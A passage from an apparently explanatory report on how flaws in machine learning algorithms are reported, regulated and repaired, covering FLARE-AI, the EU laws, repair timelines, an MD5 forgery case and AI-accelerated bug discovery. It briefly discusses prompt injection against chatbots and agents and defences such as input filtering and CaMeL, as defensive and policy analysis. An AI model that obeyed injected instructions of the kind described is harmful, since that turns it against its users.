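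FLARE-AI has about 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI doesn't accept reports involving such material and directs them to the authorities instead. For other reports, it produces a machine-readable file and a list of suggested recipients. If the finder names a particular model, the list includes its developer along with security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The finder can choose which of them receive the report, or download it and send it privately.

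One option is to report the flaw through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE identifiers. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* carries a notice that anyone who wants CISA to act must use a separate platform, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026.

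There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. Before the release, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found, and the developers corrected confusing terms and added missing options. Those sessions tested the form but not whether it led anyone to repair a flaw sooner. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the site as a demonstration that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard it as a first step whose success depends on whether AI companies take part.

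The site can send one report about a flaw in a method to a dozen companies, but someone still has to identify the companies that use the method, which is harder. The FLARE-AI developers leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work.

### Legal duties

Two European laws partly make up for the lack of an owner by placing duties on the companies that sell products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software in them. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027. A research paper on a new attack does not trigger the reporting duty unless someone uses the attack against a product.

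Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and it mentions adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Article 73 requires providers of such systems to report serious incidents. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including adversarial testing and incident reporting.

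Neither law makes anyone responsible for an algorithm. A manufacturer must protect and report on its own product, but a second manufacturer that uses the same method may learn nothing from that report. FLARE-AI does not yet solve this problem, because it does not prepare reports in the form regulators require.

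## How flaws are repaired and how long it takes

Developers have used six kinds of repair on the flaws described so far. Replacing the method or changing a default can remove a flaw, while restricting an interface, retraining, filtering inputs and limiting the damage usually only mitigate it.

### Six kinds of repair

Replacing the method is the most complete repair. For example, whole-number noise removes the gaps that floating-point arithmetic leaves in private statistics. The main drawback is that replacement doesn't fix what the old method has already produced. A statistic published with faulty noise stays public, and a model trained with the wrong average keeps its weights until someone retrains it. Settings chosen for the old method may also need to change. The developers of Tulu 3 needed a different step size after correcting how they averaged losses.

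Changing a library's default gives a better method to programmers who have never heard of the flaw. For example, TRL's version of GRPO no longer divides by each answer's length by default. A new default may fix only part of the flaw, and TRL's removes only part of the length bias. Changing a default also makes new results harder to compare with old ones, and it doesn't help projects that stay on an old version of the library.

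Google and OpenAI restricted their interfaces so that customers could no longer combine the two features that exposed a model's final layer. The fix required no retraining, but customers lost a use of the product, and the attack remained possible at about fifteen times the original cost.

Retraining is the main mitigation for adversarial examples. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment it doubled the error rate on unaltered pictures. Filtering inputs, as Anthropic does to catch prompt injections, doesn't change the model's weights, so it suits a model already in use. But a filter adds computation to every request, may block harmless text, and protects less once attackers adapt to it.

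CaMeL limits the damage from prompt injection by controlling which actions an agent can take. It does not rely on recognising the attack, so it also works against new injections. Agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL, down from 84% without it.

Ordinary software also needs a mix of repair methods. Shi and colleagues examined 41 repairs to MCP servers, the programs that connect language models to tools. In 19 cases developers rewrote the dangerous operation safely, in 17 they cleaned the input, in three they removed the feature, and in two they isolated it from the rest of the system. The average repair changed about 204 lines of code in three files, and four of the 41 left the flaw exploitable. A larger study, cited in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the whole vulnerability.

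Lbath and colleagues also graded the evidence for 15 defensive measures in ordinary software. The only one to earn the top grade was writing programs in languages that prevent most memory errors. This measure is the closest equivalent to replacing a flawed machine learning method. Memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. However, that evidence is about new code, and converting large existing programs is still an unsolved problem.

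### How long the six flaws took

The next table lists the intervals between the dates at the end of each flaw section, with separate rows where a section covered several flaws. Zero means both events fell in the same month, or in the same year if only the year is known. The last column also gives the approximate time from the first description to December 2026.

| Flaw | Description to demonstration on a deployed system | Description to first repair | State in late 2026 |
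|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, spam filters | 0 | 0 (mitigation) | Unfixed, 22 years |
| Adversarial examples, deep networks | 5 years 3 months | 0 for a first version, 1 year for a practical one (mitigation) | Unfixed, 13 years |
| Image resizing | 1 year 8 months | Safe methods already existed | Fixed in some places, 9 years |
| Adam, weight decay | No demonstration | 0 | Fix optional, 9 years |
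| Adam, convergence | No demonstration | 0 | Fix optional, 8 years |
| Gradient accumulation | About 3 years | About 3 years | Fixed in some libraries, 5 years |
| GRPO length bias | 0 | 0 | Partly fixed, under 2 years |
| Sparse vector technique | No demonstration | Fix about a year older than the description | Fixed in correct versions, 11 years |
| Gaps in noise | 0 | 0 on paper, up to 10 years in Google's library | Fixable, 14 years |
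| Sensitivity of sums | 9 years 9 months | About 10 years | Fixable, 14 years |
| Shuffled batches | No demonstration on a product | Up to 8 years | Fixable, 10 years |
| Prompt injection | 4 months | 2 years 2 months (mitigation) | Unfixed, 4 years 7 months |
| Final-layer leak | 0 | 0 (mitigation) | Harder to exploit, under 3 years |
| Message sizes | 0 | 0 (mitigation) | Mitigated by some providers, under 3 years |
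| Shared prompt caches | Under a year | At most 14 months | Fixed by some providers, 2–3 years |

In ten of the 15 rows, the first repair appeared no later than the first description, so the median interval between description and repair is zero. This is partly because researchers often propose a remedy in the same paper that describes a flaw, and those who warn a vendor privately may wait for a mitigation before they publish. But a remedy in a paper doesn't protect anyone until programmers adopt it. Mironov described both the gaps in noise and a repair for them in a 2012 paper, and the earliest date recorded here for that repair in Google's library is 2022.

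The sample is too small and selective for an average. It consists of well-known cases chosen by hand, so it omits flaws that were repaired quietly or have never been found. This choice could make the intervals look too long, because adversarial examples are famous partly for having gone unrepaired for so long, or too short, because a flaw with a neat solution makes a more attractive paper. Several rows are also related, since four concern differential privacy and four concern training. The table does show that major libraries can lack a repair for years after it becomes available.

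Open cases cause a further problem for any average. Suppose an analyst follows five flaws. Developers repair one after 10 days and another after 30. The analyst loses track of a third after 20 days, when it is still open, and the remaining two are open after 100. The two repaired flaws took 20 days on average, but that figure ignores the slowest cases. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, counts each flaw for as long as someone watched it:

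share still open after t days = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every repair date up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of repairs on that date and nᵢ the number of flaws still open and under observation just before it. Here the share is (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/3), or 53%, so the median repair time is more than 100 days. The method corrects for unfinished cases, but not for the way someone chose the sample.

### MD5, a flaw with an owner and a replacement

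Cryptography has a longer history for comparison. MD5 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 128 bits long. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so a signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same fingerprint. Two such files are called a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, so security depends on nobody being able to find one. For a good hash function with k-bit fingerprints, finding a collision by trial takes about 2^(k/2) attempts, or 2^64 for MD5's length.

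*Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011) traces the first partial result against MD5 to 1993. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's central step, but only from a starting value he had chosen himself, and cryptographers began to recommend other functions. Researchers produced collisions for the whole of MD5 in 2004, and two years later an ordinary notebook computer could find one in about a minute.

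*MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) describes a useful attack in which the colliding files were working certificates rather than random-looking data. Browsers trust a website if a recognised certificate authority has signed its certificate, and some authorities still signed MD5 fingerprints. The researchers bought an ordinary website certificate that they had designed to collide with a second one, so the authority's signature was valid for both. The second certificate let its holder issue trusted certificates for any website, and all common browsers would have accepted it. The researchers withheld the key details of their method until March 2009 to give the authorities time to change.

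Microsoft's response shows that even in cryptography it can be unclear who is responsible for fixing a flaw. Microsoft wrote in its advisory that the problem was not a vulnerability in a Microsoft product and needed no update, since other signing methods had long been available. It barred the certificate authorities in its programme from signing with MD5 starting on 15 January 2009. But Marc Stevens, one of the researchers behind the forged certificate, told Communications of the ACM that Microsoft itself was still using MD5 signatures at least a year later.

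Flame, a malicious program discovered in May 2012, exploited flaws that Microsoft had missed and spread by posing as a Windows security update. Microsoft (2012) confirmed that Flame's makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that newer versions of Windows would accept. Versions older than Windows Vista could be attacked without a collision, so MD5 was not the only flaw.

On 13 August 2013 Microsoft (2013) released an update that made Windows reject certificates with MD5 fingerprints. It waited until 11 February 2014 to install the update automatically, so that administrators could first find and replace their old certificates. Microsoft's *MD5 signature hash deprecation and your infrastructure* lists exceptions to this rule for certificates that companies issue for their own use and for programs signed before March 2009.

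The automatic update came about nine and a half years after the 2004 collisions and about 18 years after Dobbertin's result. Yet MD5 would also have a zero in the table's repair column, because safer functions were available before 2004. SHA-1 dates from 1995 and the stronger SHA-2 family from 2001.

### What cryptography had that machine learning lacks

The Internet Engineering Task Force published MD5's specification in 1992 and could later withdraw its approval of MD5 for particular uses. NIST developed the replacements and was already running a competition for the next one in 2008. Machine learning mostly lacks such bodies, although some projects, such as OpenDP, maintain reference code for their part of the field.

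A cryptographic standard also has a precise requirement, and a single collision proves that a hash function does not meet it. Turner and Chen could therefore judge MD5 use by use. They ruled it unacceptable for signatures, saw no urgent need to remove it where an attacker would need more than a collision, and still accepted it for catching accidental errors. Image classifiers have no agreed equivalent, because the standard that a person should notice no difference is hard to define and test.

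The replacements were also nearly interchangeable with the algorithms they replaced. SHA-2 does the same job as MD5 with a longer fingerprint, whereas nobody knows how to train an image classifier to eliminate adversarial examples without losing accuracy. But a replacement can also be flawed. Cryptographers had found weaknesses in SHA-1 by 2005, so organisations that moved to it from MD5 had to move again.

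Certificates are also easy to check. Each one lists its hash function, and a few browser and operating system makers decide which certificates to trust. After its update, Windows checked every certificate between a website and the trusted authority and could log the ones it rejected. Model weight files, by contrast, have no standard label for the averaging rule or optimiser used to train them, and no program blocks weights from loading because they were trained badly.

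Differential privacy comes closest to cryptography, with an exact definition, proofs and tested replacements, but several of its flaws took eight to ten years to repair. Good theory was evidently not enough when nobody could make programs reject faulty noise. Even with MD5, the people who could make programs reject it took years to do so.

### What each clock measures

Studies of ordinary software give much shorter times, but they start and stop the clock at different points:

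| Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages used by language-model projects | Flaw becomes public | Developers release a fixed version | Median 25 days, for flaws fixed after disclosure |
| MCP servers | First public report | Developers commit corrected code | Mean 37.3 days, for fixed flaws |
| Zero Day Initiative | Private report to the vendor | Vendor releases a fix | Yearly medians of 96–119 days, for fixed flaws |

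The 25-day figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which covers 890 vulnerabilities in packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects. Developers fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure and another 28% afterwards. They had not fixed the remaining 3.1%, which were in less popular packages. Much of the data comes from TensorFlow, which accounted for 200 of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021. A single TensorFlow release fixed 117 minor flaws, so the results partly reflect one team's schedule.

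The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers, reports them privately and gives vendors 120 days to respond. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time stayed within that deadline every year from 2016 to 2026. These vendors were not necessarily slower than the package developers, because the two groups' times were measured differently. If a vendor works on a privately reported flaw for 100 days and then publishes the flaw and the fix together, the Zero Day Initiative counts 100 days. Liu and colleagues would count the same flaw as fixed by the time of disclosure, so the 25-day median excludes the months of private work.

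The mean for MCP servers leaves out flaws that developers had not repaired. Maintainers mitigated 41 of the 53 and left 12 open, and the unpatched flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when Shi and colleagues stopped collecting data. If those 12 had all been repaired on that day, the mean for the full set would be

(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 53 ≈ 50 days,

so the true figure must be higher than that.

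These repair times exclude the time before a flaw is discovered and after its fix is released. In the package study, the median flaw was in the code for 56.2 months before it became public, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. The true median may be higher, because the data cannot include flaws that are still hidden. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that, once released, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

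Some algorithm-level flaws have been addressed as quickly as ordinary ones. OpenAI restricted its interface about three months after Carlini and colleagues notified it of the final-layer leak, and Hugging Face began correcting gradient accumulation within a day of the Hans' report. In both cases, one organisation controlled the affected code and could change it without waiting for new research. The long intervals in the earlier table come mostly from cases that lacked at least one of these advantages.

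### Testing the explanations for delay

The most obvious explanation for slow repairs is that nobody owns the flaw, and the gradient accumulation error supports this. Every affected library had maintainers, but nobody was responsible for telling all of them. verl fixed the error 13 months after Transformers did, and OpenRLHF still had it after 18 months. But an owner can fix a flaw only if a remedy exists. Chatbots have had owners for as long as prompt injection has been known, and it took more than two years for any of those owners to ship even an early mitigation.

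Companies also need to know which of their products use a flawed method, but few keep an inventory of methods. The developers of the driving system OpenEMMA had not known that two defects in Transformers affected them. But an inventory does not lead to repairs by itself. Of the 52 projects that Liu and colleagues studied, 33 listed the packages they needed in files that any scanner can read, and 25 of those 33 allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Only nine of the 52 projects had merged any change that dealt with a vulnerability, though some of the others may have been abandoned research code.

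Lost accuracy convincingly explains why adversarial training has been adopted slowly, since it makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. It also explains why the inventors of faulty privacy methods had little to gain from adding enough noise. But it does not explain why errors in training algorithms were slow to be fixed. AMSGrad did at least as well as Adam in its first tests, yet Adam is still more popular. The averaging error in gradient accumulation went uncorrected for years, even though fixing it improved the models slightly.

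The strongest evidence that compatibility concerns delay repairs comes from the MD5 case, because Microsoft explained its schedule. It held back automatic installation for six months because the update would break certificates that companies still relied on, and it exempted older signed programs. The same concern probably kept unsafe resizing methods as defaults. Compatibility can slow even routine updates. Among package requirements that named one exact version, 19.8% named a vulnerable one. StarCoder, a model for writing code, required a vulnerable version of Transformers. Among looser requirements, 28.5% allowed a vulnerable version.

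It is harder to establish whether practitioners don't know about the flaws, because the evidence comes from individual cases and not from surveys. Spring and colleagues saw no clear line of communication between the researchers who study flaws in algorithms and the people who run systems that use them. The OpenEMMA case fits that view. MD5 is a counterexample, because certificate authorities are specialists in cryptography and some of them kept using it after years of public warnings. Microsoft had banned MD5 but missed one of its own services, either because people in one part of the organisation didn't know what those in another part knew, or because they knew and didn't act.

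Repairs also seem to be delayed because people wait for a convincing demonstration. Mironov warned about rounding in sums in 2012, but maintainers began repairs only in 2022, when Casacuberta and colleagues attacked their libraries. The averaging error drew little attention from 2021 until the Hans measured its effect in 2024. Verisign stopped using MD5 for the affected brand of certificates once the forged certificate became public, four years after the first collisions. Adversarial examples still have no fix, even though a 2019 demonstration used stickers to steer a Tesla into another lane. Demonstrations therefore seem to shorten the delay when a remedy is already available, as it was in more than half of the cases in the table.

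### More bugs at the same speed

Language models have greatly increased the number of known bugs to repair. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Among bugs in code of known age, severe ones at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Only about 2.5% of the records list an AI system as the finder, but the true share could be much larger because most records list no tool.

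The time to repair has not clearly changed. The Zero Day Initiative's median repair time was 148 days in the latest quarter, the highest in the series, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. Google became slightly faster at fixing bugs in its Chrome browser. Its median for outside reports was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. It fixed bugs in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI as the finder, but those reports may have been easier to act on or about more urgent bugs.

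The median repair time can stay steady while the backlog grows, because it includes only bugs that have been fixed. If a team can repair 100 bugs a month and receives 200, it can keep repairing the most urgent ones as quickly as before while another 100 pile up every month. Volunteer maintainers show signs of this. By November 2026, outside maintainers had fixed 165 of the 3,216 bugs that Anthropic had sent them directly, or 5%, and 25% of the bugs that a security firm had reviewed first. Some of the reports were recent, so these shares may rise. Fix rates were also low in earlier years. Between 2019 and 2023, developers fixed only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an older automated tester for Linux, within 90 days.

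Programs that selected their reports more carefully had a much larger share fixed, 58–94%. For example, maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 bugs reported by Google's Big Sleep. The programs also differed in their targets and in how serious the bugs were, so careful selection may not explain the whole gap.

Project Glasswing allows a more controlled comparison. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these companies with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The basic equation is

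log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access,

where N is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in a firm's products in a month, and access is 1 for a firm that has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for lasting differences in size, and the month effect for changes that affect everyone. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per company each month. A fictitious launch date one year earlier produced no effect, which suggests that the two groups had not already been drifting apart.

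The size of the effect depends on the comparison. When the comparison was with 26 large firms outside China over a shorter period, the estimate was 0.339, an increase of about 40%. This estimate was much less certain. Those firms had access to better public models than the Chinese firms did, and the comparison ended before the steepest part of the rise.

Mosk found no slowdown in repairs. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, the data rule out an increase of more than about 13% in the time these companies took to fix them, relative to other vendors. Linux distributions, which had no access to the model, still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users. The companies' own staff also found about 32 bugs a month per company instead of four. That probably helped, because people inside a company can pass a bug straight to the programmers responsible for the code.

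The result covers only the bugs that companies disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The extra disclosures came to about 470 a month across the 13 companies. Publishing 10,000 at that rate would take about 21 months, so there may be a backlog that neither study can measure.

Faster discovery also makes embargoes harder to keep, because they depend on few other people finding the same bug. An older estimate of the chance of rediscovery was about 5.7% a year. In 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

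OpenAI drew on its two-month response to the PHP flaws for a plan that it published in October. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

- Maintainers and researchers confirm the bug, write a fix, and have AI models search for ways around it.
- Organisations that protect many others, such as hosting providers, receive early notice.
- The group informs governments.
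- Maintainers widen the circle to more distributors and operators.
- After the patch is public, the group helps operators to install it.

Maintainers decide who learns of a bug early based on how many people an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The group reconsiders the timetable if the bug leaks or attackers start to use it. OpenAI has also asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a vulnerability to patch systems they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to.

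The plan would suit a flaw in a shared resizing or privacy library, which has maintainers, distributors and a patch. It would be less useful for adversarial examples, for which nobody can write a patch. Errors in training fall in between, because maintainers can correct a library and help everyone install the new version, but the owners of models trained with the old one have to decide whether the improvement justifies retraining.
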